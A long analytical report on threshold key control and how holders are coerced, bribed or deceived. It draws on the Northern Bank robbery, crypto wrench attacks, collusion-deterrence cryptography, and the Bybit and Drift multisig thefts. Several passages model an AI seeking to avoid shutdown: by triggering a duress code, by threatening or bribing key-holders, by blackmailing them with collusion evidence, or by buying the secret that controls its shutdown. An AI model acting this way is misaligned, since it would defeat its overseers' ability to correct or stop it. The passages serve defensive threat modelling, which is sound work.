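A threshold forces an attacker to threaten more people, but a gang can threaten all of them on the same night. In December 2004, robbers stole £26.5 million from the Northern Bank's headquarters in Belfast by holding relatives of two employees hostage and sending the employees to work.

### The Northern Bank robbery

At about 10 p.m. on Sunday 19 December, three masked men came to the home of Chris Ward, a bank official, on the western outskirts of Belfast. According to Crime+Investigation, at least two of them held four people there, including Ward's parents and brother, for more than 24 hours. The gang made Ward go with them to the County Down home of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan. Two men posing as police officers had arrived there first, RTÉ reported. The gang then took McMullan's wife away and held her somewhere else.

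Ward and McMullan were key-holders for the vault, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank robbery case collapses in Belfast*. On Monday both went to work as usual. Early that evening, Ward carried about £1 million out of the building in a sports bag and handed it to one of the robbers, apparently as a test. No police appeared, so the gang brought a van to the bank, filled it, and came back for a second load.

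Ward and McMullan both knew what was wrong, as a two-person rule requires, but reporting it could have got their relatives killed. The gang had given both men the same reason to keep quiet, so the second key-holder added almost no protection.

The police, an official monitoring commission, and the British and Irish governments all blamed the robbery on the Provisional IRA, which denied it. Prosecutors accused Ward of being the gang's inside man. He admitted helping the robbers but said they had threatened to kill his family, according to the Associated Press' *Charges Dropped Against Men in 2004 Northern Bank Heist* (2005). The Independent reported that an essential part of the case against him was how he came to be on the late shift that day. The trial collapsed in October 2008 when the prosecution offered no further evidence. The judge found him not guilty, saying "I could not arrive at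 any other verdict", according to 4NI.

Coerced and corrupt holders both use their keys correctly, so a threshold check gives the same result either way. In this case, four years of investigation also didn't produce enough evidence to prove collusion. The argument over the rota suggests that a gang has to know in advance who will have the keys on a particular day. If a bank chose its key-holders at random each morning, it would be much harder for a gang to plan whom to threaten the night before.

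Police call this kind of crime a tiger kidnapping, because the criminals stalk their victims first. In February 2009, another gang robbed the Bank of Ireland's cash centre in Dublin this way. It forced Shane Travers, a 24-year-old junior employee, to remove €7.6 million by taking his girlfriend and two other people hostage. Ireland's justice minister criticised the bank for not following established protocols. The gang needed to coerce only one employee directly, so any shared controls in the bank's protocols didn't stop him from leaving with the money.

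Taking hostages requires a lot of people, though, and the number grows with every holder. The Northern Bank gang needed people to guard one family for a day, others to hold McMullan's wife, and a crew for the van. Each extra household also brings another chance that a neighbour or relative will raise the alarm. If that chance is independently 10% for each household, the chance of at least one alarm is 19% for two households, 27% for three and 41% for five.

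### Violent attacks on owners of digital money

Someone who keeps cryptocurrency at home usually controls it with a single private key. Olejnik, in *Physical attacks on crypto holders*, points out that there is no bank to stop a transfer, so an attacker only has to force the owner to make one. People in the industry call this a wrench attack, after a web comic in which criminals hit the owner with a five-dollar wrench instead of trying to break the code.

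CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* counted 72 wrench attacks worldwide in 2025, 75% more than in 2024. Jameson Lopp, who has kept his own log for a decade, recorded about 70, according to The Block's *'A record year for wrench attacks'* (2026). CertiK's *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026) counted 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. The increase came in the first quarter, as the second quarter had 17 attacks in both years.

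CertiK, a security company that sells protection to executives, counts only public incidents that it can verify from sources such as court documents, police statements and news reports, so it misses many cases. It counted 33 of its 52 attacks in France, but the French interior minister reported 77 there over the same six months. Victims also often keep quiet. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 attacks described in interviews with ten victims and experts. The victims had reported only two of these attacks to the police.

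Ordekian and colleagues analysed 105 attacks that reached the news from 2014 to 2023, mainly from Lopp's list, and found that 70 succeeded, 29 failed and 6 had no clear outcome. The success rate has since fallen. Chainalysis, a firm that traces digital payments, reports that 67% of attempts led to a payment in 2024, 49% in 2025 and 26% in the first half of 2026, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). Chainalysis attributes the fall to a wave of less selective attacks in France rather than to shared control.

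There is very little evidence on whether shared control protects victims. CertiK and Ordekian and colleagues both recommend multisig wallets, which pay out only when a set number of separate keys have signed, but neither compares outcomes for victims with and without one. The closest evidence comes from two attacks in which the victims made the transfer but an exchange held it for 24 hours, long enough for them to stop it. The exchange, a third party that wasn't present, protected those victims by delaying payment rather than by holding a key.

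The evidence that attacks spread to other people is stronger. Chainalysis found that attackers targeted relatives or acquaintances of the owner in about 25% to 30% of cases by early 2026, compared with almost none in 2021. In France the figure was over 40%. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 kidnappers in Paris seized a man whose son had made a fortune in cryptocurrency, cut off one of the man's fingers and sent the son a video. People can therefore become targets without holding a key, though these figures don't show that shared control causes such attacks, because most of the owners probably had full control of their money.

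A hostage can also defeat a threshold. In January 2025, kidnappers seized David Balland, a cofounder of the wallet company Ledger, and severed his finger. They sent a video of his hand to the company's executives and demanded a huge ransom, according to Roberts (2025). French commandos freed him after two days. Suppose five executives each have a key and any three can approve a payment. A gang that kidnaps one of their colleagues can threaten all five with a single video instead of visiting three homes. The kidnapping is then a common-cause failure, and adding more executives who care about the same colleague makes payment more likely.

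### Alarms and lies

A duress code looks like a normal code but silently sends an alarm. Having several holders makes such codes more useful, because any of them might send the alarm. If each of three threatened holders has an independent 50% chance of using theirs, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. However, Ward and McMullan would have had good reason not to use one, since a police car outside the bank could have got their relatives killed.

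The alarm could freeze the system instead of calling the police, but then every holder has a veto. An AI that wanted to prevent its own shutdown would need only to obtain one duress code or provoke one holder into entering theirs.

A panic password goes further by making the attacker think the demand has succeeded. Clark and Hengartner (2008), in *Panic Passwords*, considered systems that give each user one real password and one false one. An attacker who knows this can demand both and pick one at random, with a 50% chance of getting the real one. In one of their alternatives, the password is five words from a fixed dictionary, and any other five words from it count as a panic password. The victim then never runs out of false passwords, however many the attacker demands.

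A panic password works well if the attacker can't see the result. An online voting system can accept a ballot cast with one and quietly leave it out of the count. But a thief who demands cryptocurrency can check whether it has arrived, so the victim needs a decoy account with real money in it. Lies sometimes work too. Ordekian and colleagues list false access details and empty wallets among the usual reasons attacks fail. Lies work less well against an attacker who knows how much the victim owns. French authorities allege that a tax official sold files that included the addresses and holdings of wealthy cryptocurrency owners.

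Deniable encryption lets someone lie about what an encrypted message said. A simple case uses a one-time pad, a random number shared by the sender and recipient. Adding a message of 13 to a pad of 9, modulo 17, gives the encrypted value 5. Under threat, the sender can claim that the message was 3 and the pad was 2, which also gives 5, and the attacker can't disprove it. Canetti, Dwork and colleagues (1997), in *Deniable Encryption*, extended the idea to public-key encryption, where the sender and recipient share no secret beforehand. In their method, the sender can invent false random choices that appear to explain the encrypted message. The attacker still has a small chance of detecting the lie, and reducing that chance requires a proportionally longer encrypted message.

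This protects old messages better than it protects a share that still works, because an attacker can test a share by trying to use it. Verifiable secret sharing makes testing easier, since the attacker can run the same check as an honest holder. A design that lets honest holders detect false shares therefore also stops a holder from deceiving a kidnapper with one.

Deniability can also hurt people who tell the truth. Some disk-encryption programs let one password open harmless files and another open a hidden compartment. Someone without a hidden compartment can't prove it, so a violent attacker who knows about the feature has no obvious point to stop.

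### Distant holders and unknown holders

CertiK recommends that a wallet's signers live in different places. A gang that can take over two homes near Belfast can't easily do the same in Belfast, Toronto and Singapore on one night. If the signers also live under different governments, one country's courts or police can't compel enough of them to sign.

Distance helps most if holders have to travel to act, as the crypto officers for the internet's root key normally do. If they can approve a request by phone, an attacker can send a video of a hostage to all of them at once. The organisers of an attack don't have to travel either. *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d'enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies* (Loupia, 2026) reports that French police arrested four people in September 2026 on suspicion of ordering kidnappings of cryptocurrency owners. Three of the suspects were prisoners who allegedly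 ran the network from their cells through social media. CertiK describes a similar structure, in which organisers recruit young men through messaging apps for a fixed fee. An organiser with enough money could hire a separate crew in each holder's city, though each crew would add to the risk of arrest.

Another defence is to keep the holders' identities secret until it is too late to threaten them. Benhamouda, Gentry and colleagues (2020), in *Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?*, designed a system for doing this with a large population of computers, of which only a small committee has shares at any time. It changes committees as follows:

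1. A lottery picks some of the computers as nominators. Each can tell privately that it has won.
2. Each nominator chooses a new committee member at random and publishes a one-time public key for it. The matching private key is encrypted so that only the new member can read it, and nobody else can tell who that is.
3. The old committee sends new shares of the same secret to these one-time keys and erases its own. Its members reveal themselves only at this step, when they no longer have anything to give an attacker.

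The system tolerates an attacker who controls roughly a quarter of the population. A quarter of the nominators would then be corrupt and nominate accomplices, and the honest nominators would also choose a corrupt member by accident a quarter of the time. The corrupt share of the committee would be 1/4 + 3/4 · 1/4, or about 44%, which leaves an honest majority if the committee is large enough for chance not to matter much.

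A company with five directors can't use this method, because it has no larger group to hide them in. Even in a large population, members know they have been chosen, so an attacker can offer money to anyone who proves they have a share. An attacker who has broken into the members' computers can also see which of them opened a nomination. The method works better when the holders are computers applying a fixed rule than when they are people judging a request, since people chosen at random may know nothing about the matter.

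### A key that its holder cannot recall

In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2012), Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues tried to give people a secret they could use but not reveal. Their method relies on implicit learning, in which people get better at a pattern without consciously knowing it, much as a typist may be unable to recite a keyboard's layout.

Volunteers recruited online played a game in which circles fell down six columns, and they had to press the matching key as each circle reached the bottom. Most of the circles followed a hidden sequence of 30 keys, with random stretches in between to disguise it. Training took 30 to 45 minutes and 3,780 key presses, during which the sequence appeared 105 times. Each sequence contained every possible pair of different keys exactly once, so no pair was more common than another. About 248 billion sequences meet this condition, so guessing the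 right one is as hard as guessing the results of 38 coin tosses.

To identify themselves, volunteers played the game again with their own sequence mixed in among unfamiliar ones. On average they hit more circles in the sequence they had practised, and they still did one and two weeks later. The researchers also tested whether an attacker could extract the sequence piece by piece, by measuring a captive's performance on short fragments. There are only 150 possible three-key fragments, but the volunteers' results on them didn't reveal the sequence.

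An average advantage across a group does not amount to a reliable test of each person. The computer also has to store the sequence to check it, so a thief could copy and practise it. Because the method recognises a person by a difference in skill, it can't produce the exact number that a Shamir share requires. It controls access to something that a machine protects, so it splits authority rather than knowledge.

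The scheme also doesn't stop an attacker from forcing the person to play the game. Bojinov and colleagues assumed that users would identify themselves at a guarded entrance, where an attacker couldn't stand over them or take their place. This would stop a kidnapper who wanted to extract the secret and use it himself. It wouldn't have stopped the Northern Bank gang, whose victims went to work without an escort and used their own access to carry out the gang's orders. Ward could have played the game correctly without consciously knowing any of his sequence.

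### Holders who cannot comply

Splitting control protects a holder best when the holder can't comply alone and the attacker knows this beforehand. A kidnapper who knows that the guards of a locked nuclear weapon don't have its code has no reason to torture them for it, but one who doesn't know may keep trying for hours. Ordekian and colleagues suggest that a multisig wallet lets victims plausibly say they can't transfer the money. An attacker may reasonably doubt this, though, because the owner of a 2-of-3 wallet could keep two keys at home for convenience.

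The crypto officers for the internet's root key are in a better position, because anyone thinking of threatening one can read in PTI's published procedures how little an officer can do alone. By contrast, FROST's threshold signatures can look like ordinary ones, which helps hide the holders from an attacker but also hides that none of them can pay alone.

A threatened holder can still comply if the others help. If a kidnapped director can phone two colleagues and they sign out of pity, the 3-of-5 rule fails. The holders could agree in advance to refuse every request made under threat, and announce this publicly. That would make kidnapping less profitable, but if it happened anyway, they would have to let a colleague suffer to protect future holders, and many people wouldn't do that.

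The cost of reaching holders matters as much as their ability to comply. Suppose €1 million is at stake, a gang spends €100,000 on each household it takes over, and each holder has an independent 50% chance of giving in. Attacking a sole owner costs €100,000 and brings in €500,000 on average. Attacking all three holders of a 3-of-3 wallet costs €300,000 and brings in only €125,000 on average, so a gang that cared about profit would not attack them.

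If an attacker can make a serious threat by message for €100, it can threaten all five holders under a 3-of-5 rule for €500, and it breaks even if each has just under a 4% chance of giving in. In laboratory tests, AI models have threatened to publish private messages. Such threats need no crew or hostages, and an AI could send them to every holder at once without the risk of arrest that the Northern Bank gang faced.

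A holder can seek help more easily when the threat is remote than when a gang is in the house. CertiK describes how attackers take victims' phones and separate them from their families so that they can't consult anyone. A holder who gets a threatening message can walk to a colleague's office or a police station, unless the attacker is watching or has convinced the holder that it is. The first holder to report a threat can warn the other four before three of them give in. This works only if the holders know who the others are and can meet without using a channel that the attacker controls. Hiding holders from one another protects them from being found, but it also prevents them from comparing threats.

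## Can holders be deterred from selling their shares?

A threatened holder may look for a chance to warn the others, but one who has accepted a bribe wants to keep it secret, and neither the buyer nor the other sellers have a reason to reveal it. Cryptographers have tried to deter such sales by making collusion produce evidence, so that holders who sell their shares risk losing more than they gain.

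### Why ordinary collusion leaves no evidence

If k holders of an ordinary Shamir secret send one another their shares, they all learn the secret. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues point out in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (2024) that the dealer can't detect this without watching the holders' private messages, let alone prove it to a judge.

Having the dealer sign every share does not reliably expose a holder who sells. If holder 2 can produce holder 1's signed share, that is meant to prove holder 1 handed it over, but holder 1 can send the share without the signature. A dishonest dealer, who knows every signed share, could also frame an innocent holder.

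The holders can even recover the secret without showing one another their shares. In secure multiparty computation, each person enters a private number and the group learns only the result. In the running example, the secret is 13 and holders 1, 2 and 3 have the shares 8, 7 and 10. Each holder multiplies their share by their Lagrange weight, which gives 7, 13 and 10 modulo 17. Each then splits their result into three random parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Holder 1 might split 7 into 2, 9 and 13, which add up to 7 modulo 17. Finally, each holder adds up the three parts they hold and announces only the total. If the totals are 6, 14 and 10, all three holders can add them modulo 17 to get the secret, 13.

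Holders can also work together to compute just the result a buyer wants, such as the highest bid in a sealed auction, without learning the rest of the secret. A holder who later wants to confess then has neither another holder's share nor the full secret to show a court.

### Tracing a pirate device

Goyal, Song and Srinivasan introduced traceable secret sharing in 2021. Their summary, *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2022), gives the example of Bob, who stores a share for Alice and sees an advertisement offering to buy it. With ordinary secret sharing, he could sell it with no penalty and no risk of getting caught. Traceable secret sharing is meant to give Alice evidence against him that a court can examine.

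*Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem) considers a group of fewer than k holders who offer their shares for sale. *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* (Hoffmann) describes the product as a box that contains some leaked shares and outputs the secret when the buyer enters the missing ones. An investigator who obtains the box can enter chosen numbers and study the results.

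The running example shows why this can expose the sellers. Suppose a box contains two shares, and holder 3 helps to test it by entering a share of 0, then a share of 1, and noting how much the output rises. The rise equals holder 3's Lagrange weight, which depends on whose shares are in the box. It is 1 if they belong to holders 1 and 2, but 15 if they belong to holders 1 and 4. All six possible pairs give different results, so two tests identify both sellers. A practical scheme must also cope with boxes that sometimes fail, and must produce evidence that the investigator couldn't have invented.

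The original construction assumed a secure protocol for joint computation between two parties, and its shares grew with the square of the secret's length. Boneh and colleagues produced the first practical versions. One of the constructions in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is about the weakest assumption in use in cryptography. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

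But tracing has a narrow scope. A box made by k or more holders can contain the secret itself, leaving no shares to trace. Dziembowski and colleagues note that tracing schemes don't cover holders who use a joint computation. Farràs and Guiot proved an impossibility result for boxes that keep a memory between tests in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (2026). The investigator also needs a box to test, and a buyer who wants the secret for private use has no reason to let one circulate.

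### Evidence that colluders can't avoid creating

Secret sharing with snitching is meant for groups of k or more colluders. It relies on a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. In the basic version, every holder must take part to recover the secret. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each holder pays a deposit into the smart contract, which acts as the judge.
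2. Each holder picks a long random number, and the dealer picks a short one.
3. In a joint computation, they combine the holders' numbers, add the dealer's number and put the result through a hash function. The contract records the output.
4. The dealer encrypts the secret with a key derived from the short number and gives every holder the encrypted version.
5. To recover the secret, the holders send their long numbers to one of their group, who combines them and tries every possible short number until the hash matches the recorded one.

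Whoever finds the match in step 5 has evidence of collusion. Before the agreed date for opening the secret, they can send the matching numbers to the contract, which checks them with a single hash and confiscates deposits. An honest holder is safe because nobody else knows their long number, so even the dealer and all the other holders together can't produce a match.

The colluders would like to run step 5 as a joint computation too, so that none of them ends up with the evidence. The scheme assumes that this is too slow, because a group that must keep its inputs hidden takes far longer to calculate each hash than a single computer does. Suppose colluders could jointly calculate about a billion hashes before the deadline. With 128 step 5 puzzles, the designers would give each short number 27 bits. Solving all the puzzles then takes about 8.6 billion hashes on average, which is about eight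 times as many as the colluders can calculate jointly, but a modern graphics card can do it in seconds. The honest holders need only 128 joint hashes to set the scheme up.

This hardness assumption is less settled than the discrete logarithm problem, because it depends on how fast joint computation becomes. An AI that found a much faster method of joint computation could let colluders avoid creating evidence. The scheme also suits only secrets with an opening date, such as sealed bids, ballots and embargoed documents, because a match is evidence of collusion only until the holders may legitimately recover the secret.

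Colluders could also get around step 5 by giving their numbers to a neutral third party, such as another smart contract, that does the search and reveals only the secret. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) designed a stronger version that still produces evidence in this case. It also doesn't require honest holders to calculate hashes jointly, so it works with any hash function, including those that are hardest to compute jointly.

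Some holders share a decryption key and use it jointly to read messages, so colluders can open one message without recovering the key. *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs* (Chiang, David and colleagues) handles this case by tying each message to a puzzle. The sender picks a random input, does a long calculation on it and uses the result to encrypt the message. The holders' shared key protects only the input. At least one holder has to learn the input and repeat the calculation to read the message, again on the assumption that a joint computation would be too slow. That holder can then prove that someone with a share of the key decrypted the message, without revealing whose share it was.

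The proof therefore exposes the group but not its individual members. This could deter a company that sells decryption as a service, because a leaked proof would ruin its reputation. It is a weaker threat to an individual who could blame a colleague.

A single keyholder could delete such a proof. For that case, Chiang and colleagues describe a different method, in which the message can't be opened until a signed record of the decryption appears on a public blockchain. This method relies on extractable witness encryption, a stronger tool that the blockchain's members can help provide.

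Gong, Kate and colleagues, in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, assume nothing about how holders collude. Under their rule, the first person to prove knowledge of the secret wins a reward, and everyone else pays a fine. Greedy colluders then race to betray one another, and those who expect to lose stay out. However, the rule provides no way to identify who took part. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, if two holders don't care about fines, a third can join them, report first and collect the reward, while the two uninvolved holders are fined.

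Gong and colleagues also designed a fairer rule that lets only certain groups recover the secret. In one example, seven holders form seven authorised groups of three. Any two holders belong to exactly one group, so two reports are enough to identify the third colluder. Innocent holders never pay, but in this example the rule reliably prevents collusion only if every holder responds to financial incentives.

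### Rewards for whistleblowers, and contracts to silence them

Evidence of collusion doesn't deter anyone if the colluder who has it keeps quiet. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies what it takes to make colluders report one another.

Suppose all five holders of a secret must collude, and each would gain $1 million. In the simplest reward scheme, each holder pays a deposit of slightly more than $1 million. If exactly one person reports the collusion, all five lose their deposits, and the whistleblower gets a reward slightly larger than the lost deposit. The whistleblower keeps the $1 million from collusion plus a small profit, while the other four end up slightly worse off than if they had stayed honest. If two or more report, nobody gets a reward. When everyone stays silent, any holder can gain by reporting, and every other outcome leaves at least one colluder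 with a loss. Holders who foresee this shouldn't collude. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems (2019)* had already used a similar argument, in which every colluder could profit by betraying the others.

But the colluders can use a smart contract too. Before they begin, each pays a second deposit into a contract that destroys all these deposits if anyone reports the collusion. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion. Criminals normally rely on trust or violence because they can't ask a court to enforce their agreements, but a smart contract can enforce an agreement even if it is illegal.

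A large enough second deposit provably defeats any reward scheme. In the example, the reward can't exceed the five original deposits, about $5 million, and the whistleblower forfeits one of them, so reporting gains at most about $4 million. A second deposit of that size cancels the gain. Anonymous reporting doesn't help, because the contract destroys everyone's money regardless of who reported. Evidence that identifies every colluder doesn't help either.

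A better reward scheme can make smart collusion expensive. It gives a lone whistleblower everyone's deposit, so raising each deposit increases the reward by a multiple of that amount. If 1,000 holders must all collude, raising each deposit by $1,000 forces each colluder to lock up roughly $1 million more, which is a strong defence for a large network. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, the same increase forces each colluder to lock up only about $2,000 more. Most arrangements in which people hold a secret have only a handful of holders, so they benefit least.

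Kelkar and colleagues found one case in which rewards for reporting collusion work however much money the colluders have. Suppose a permanent group of holders sells an illicit signature to a passing client, who can prove the sale. The holders' deposits stay locked for as long as they run the service, so the client could report them years later. To be safe, the holders would have to lock up the client's money forever too, and a normal client wouldn't agree to that for one signature.

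All of these schemes need an estimate of what collusion is worth. This is simple for a wallet that contains $3 million, but Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that the gain from a pair of conflicting signatures could be arbitrarily large for a group that signs legal documents.

### The price when a leaked key keeps working

A stolen key may go on opening new messages for years, unlike a stolen $3 million, which can be spent only once. In *When One Leak Pays Forever*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculated how large a penalty must be to deter holders from selling such a key. Their main example is a group of holders that keeps financial transactions secret until their order is final. A trader who can read the transactions early can profit in every round.

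To deter a sale, the penalty must be at least the present value of everything the sale unlocks. Let v be the value of one round and δ the weight that the colluders give to a payment one round later. If a leaked key works forever, it is worth v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1 − δ). If v is $1 million and δ is 0.95, the key is worth $20 million, so a penalty based on one round's profit would be too small by a factor of 20.

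Detection is rarely certain, and the fine has to rise to compensate. The next table uses the same v and δ.

| What one sale unlocks | Fine if detection is certain | Fine if detection has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One round | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| Four rounds | $3.7 million | $9.3 million |
| Every later round | $20 million | $50 million |

If three holders can sell the key and share the penalty equally, the last row requires each of them to risk $6.7 million, or $16.7 million if the chance of detection is 40%. Few individuals could post a deposit that large.

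The penalty is very sensitive to δ, rising from $20 million to $100 million when δ is 0.99. If a round lasts one day and colluders discount future money at 5% a year, the multiplier is about 7,300 and the penalty is $7.3 billion. Patient colluders are therefore the hardest to deter, and an AI that expects to run for a long time might be very patient.

If the key changes often, a much smaller penalty can deter holders from selling. When every round has its own independent key, a $1 million penalty is enough at any value of δ. Share refresh doesn't have the same effect, because it leaves the key unchanged. Deriving each round's key from one long-lasting key doesn't help either if the same holders have shares of the long-lasting key. According to Lin and colleagues, the Shutter network, which uses round keys to hide blockchain transactions, has this structure, so a penalty there has to cover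 every round until the network generates a new long-lasting key.

Estimating v is also difficult. Lin and colleagues used data on 196,691 attacks in which traders exploited seeing Ethereum transactions in advance. The median profit was about $24, but the largest was over $20,000. For a key that lasts 32 rounds, the penalty would be $770 based on the median profit and almost $643,000 based on the largest.

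The calculation assumes that a leak becomes public and that the sellers can no longer serve as holders. If nobody finds out who sold the key, the sellers will receive shares of the next key and can sell that too, so frequent key changes lose much of their benefit. For secrets that should never come out, such as individual votes, even $20 million could be too low, because a sale may also expose past rounds.

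### Holders whom fines don't deter

A fine deters holders who weigh it against a bribe, but someone whose child is a hostage would give up the deposit. The fine might also make matters worse, because a holder who has given in to a threat and wants to warn the others could lose the deposit by admitting it. The contract could exempt coerced holders, but corrupt ones would then claim that someone had threatened them, and the Northern Bank case showed how hard such a claim can be to disprove.

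Deceived holders don't think they are doing anything wrong, so they don't expect to be fined. A large deposit may make them check requests more carefully, but it also penalises them for missing a forgery that would have fooled anyone. Holders who believe that an AI deserves the secret may accept the fine because they think handing it over is right. Gong and colleagues' rules allow for some holders who act against their own interests, but under a 3-of-5 threshold, three such holders can recover the secret whatever the penalty.

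Dziembowski and colleagues state that snitching schemes cannot be secure if a single adversary controls k holders, because nobody could betray it. Their scheme depends on colluders who distrust one another. If three of the five holders were copies of the same AI system, or devices that one AI had taken over, they could share everything without the risk of betrayal.

Bribing three people is different because each has separate interests, but they don't have to deal with one another. Each could send their numbers to the AI, which would do the search and be the only one with evidence of the collusion. The AI has no deposit to lose, and it can use the evidence to blackmail the holders it bribed. Holders who foresee this have a good reason not to sell. To reassure them, the AI could lock up its own money forever. Kelkar and colleagues' passing client would refuse to do this, but an AI that needs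 the secret once and has little other use for money might agree.

The AI itself would be hard to punish. A court can't imprison it, and fines mean little to a system that doesn't value money for its own sake or can hide what it has. Its developer could be liable, which gives the developer a reason to supervise the AI but doesn't directly deter it. People could threaten to shut the AI down or retrain it, but that threat is weakest when the secret on sale controls the shutdown, because an AI that succeeds in buying it may no longer have to fear either one.

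Deterrence then depends on what the holders themselves stand to lose. In *TEEBFT*, Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025) argue that this can be enough for large cloud companies. In their model, colluders who get caught lose their prize and pay a penalty. Collusion by k holders breaks even when the total prize equals k times the penalty per holder times the odds of detection (the chance of being caught divided by the chance of escaping). They assume a penalty of $135 billion in lost market value per company and a 15% chance of detection, from an estimate that authorities catch 13% to 17% of price-fixing cartels a year. Three companies would need a prize of about $71 billion to break even. Since thieves could take only about 6% of the assets before someone noticed, Shamis and colleagues conclude that the arrangement could protect $1.19 trillion.

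The same formula is much less reassuring for individuals. If three people each have $2 million to lose and a 15% chance of getting caught, a total bribe of about $1.06 million, or roughly $350,000 each, breaks even. Better evidence that raised the chance of detection to 90% would raise the total break-even bribe to $54 million. But an AI that wants the secret for its own purposes can offer more than any estimate of the secret's market value, so knowing the size of the deposit mostly helps it work out how much to offer.

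The figure for companies is also less reliable than it looks, because an engineer with access to the machine might sell the key and would bear very little of a $135 billion fall in the company's value. The second calculation therefore fits three engineers at three companies better than the first does. A penalty also won't deter holders who expect the AI to be in charge by the time anyone tries to collect it.

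Rewarding holders who report a bribe before they sell avoids several of these problems. It doesn't require a way to punish the briber, and an honest holder risks nothing by claiming the reward. Each extra holder the AI approaches also adds to its risk of exposure. Holders might invent offers to collect the money, so the reward should depend on evidence, such as a payment they hand over. Rewards would still miss an AI that can make its request look legitimate and so never offers a bribe.

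## What happens when the holders are deceived about what they approve?

An attacker who can disguise a request doesn't need to threaten or bribe anyone. In the cryptocurrency thefts from the exchanges Bybit in February 2025 and Drift in April 2026, loyal holders used their own keys to approve transactions that gave the attackers control of other people's money.

### How a multisig wallet collects approvals

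In a multisig wallet, each holder has a complete private key rather than a share of one, as in Shamir's scheme. A smart contract checks that enough holders have signed.

BlockSec, a blockchain security company, describes a product called Safe as the de facto standard for wallets of this kind. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain how Safe gathers approvals:

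1. One signer enters a transaction on Safe's website and signs it.
2. Safe's server stores the transaction and the signature, and the website shows the other signers that a transaction is waiting.
3. The other signers look at the transaction on the website and add their signatures.
4. Once there are enough signatures, anyone can send them to the blockchain along with the transaction. The smart contract checks the signatures and carries out the transaction.

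Signers often keep their private keys in hardware wallets, small devices that sign on request without revealing the key to the laptop. The signer first sees a summary of the transaction on the website, such as a transfer of ether to the company's own account. The hardware wallet then shows the data it is about to sign, and the signer approves on the device.

A small screen can easily show a simple payment, which has only a recipient and an amount. But a transaction can also run a function of another smart contract, and the instructions for doing so are a long string of letters and digits. The EIP-712 standard lets a device show labelled fields instead of that string. Rivas and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't translate instructions nested inside a field, because the device can't determine what they do.

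Blind signing means approving data that the signer can't read or check. It makes the signing device's screen almost useless as a safeguard, because the signer has to assume that the string on the screen matches the summary on the website. If every signer uses the same website, they all depend on the same summary.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether in a cold wallet, one whose keys stay offline. Transfers from this Safe wallet needed three signatures. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, and Bybit lost about $1.46 billion (The Hacker News, 2026).

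The attack began earlier that month at Safe, where attackers tricked a developer and took over his workstation, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. They stole temporary credentials that let them into Safe's cloud account without passing its usual login checks, and worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid attention. They then altered the code of Safe's website.

The website worked as usual for other customers. When someone signed a transaction from Bybit's cold wallet, the altered code saved the genuine transaction and sent a different one to the signer's device. After the signer approved the false transaction, the code restored the genuine one and attached the signature for the false one to it. Rivas and colleagues infer that every signer saw the intended transfer on the website.

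The false transaction replaced the wallet's rules. Safe wallets can run another contract's code as if it were their own, and the attackers had written a contract that used this ability to switch the wallet to new rules. They gave the contract's function the same name and format as an ordinary token transfer. Once three people had signed, the attackers sent the transaction to the blockchain themselves. They then controlled the wallet and emptied it of 401,347 ether and other assets without another signature.

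The hardware wallets did receive the false data, so a careful signer could have caught the change. One field had changed from 0 to 1, so Bybit's wallet would run outside code as its own. Even a signer who knew this might have let it pass, because Bybit had intentionally approved a transaction of the same type on 14 January. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device.

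Investigators found that someone had removed the altered code from Safe's website two minutes after the theft (Sikder, 2025, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*). Bybit stated that two outside forensic firms had found no sign of a compromise in its own systems. No one had stolen a key, no signer was disloyal, and the smart contract had correctly counted three genuine signatures.

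Bybit could have anticipated this kind of attack. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* points to similar breaches the previous year at two other cryptocurrency companies, WazirX (which lost $230 million) and Radiant Capital (which lost $50 million). In each case, the attackers targeted people and procedures rather than flaws in the wallet's code.

### The Drift theft

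Drift runs an exchange on Solana, a blockchain network. A five-person Security Council controlled the exchange's most sensitive settings, and any two members could change them.

The attackers spent about six months preparing. According to Devitt's *Six Months in the Making* (2026), people who claimed to represent a trading firm approached Drift's contributors at a major cryptocurrency conference in autumn 2025 and said they wanted to connect their business to the exchange. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* reports that the attackers also compromised devices with malicious code that they distributed through a legitimate app store.

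Solana normally limits the damage from a mistaken signature by making signed transactions expire after about 90 seconds. Each transaction refers to a recent block, which determines when it expires. A durable nonce replaces this reference with a stored value, and the transaction stays valid until someone updates that value. This helps signers who need more time because they keep their keys offline, but they can't withdraw a signature unless they control the stored value.

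BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the last three weeks from blockchain records and Drift's own timeline:

- On 11 March, the attackers started preparing a worthless token called CarbonVote. They created 750 million units and traded some with themselves to produce a price history of about $1.
- By 23 March, at least two council members had signed transactions in advance. Four accounts for durable nonces appeared that day, two of them linked to council members and two under the attackers' control.
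- On 27 March, Drift moved to a new council configuration because one member was changing. This made the signatures that the attackers had collected worthless.
- By 30 March, the attackers had two approvals again, this time under the new configuration.
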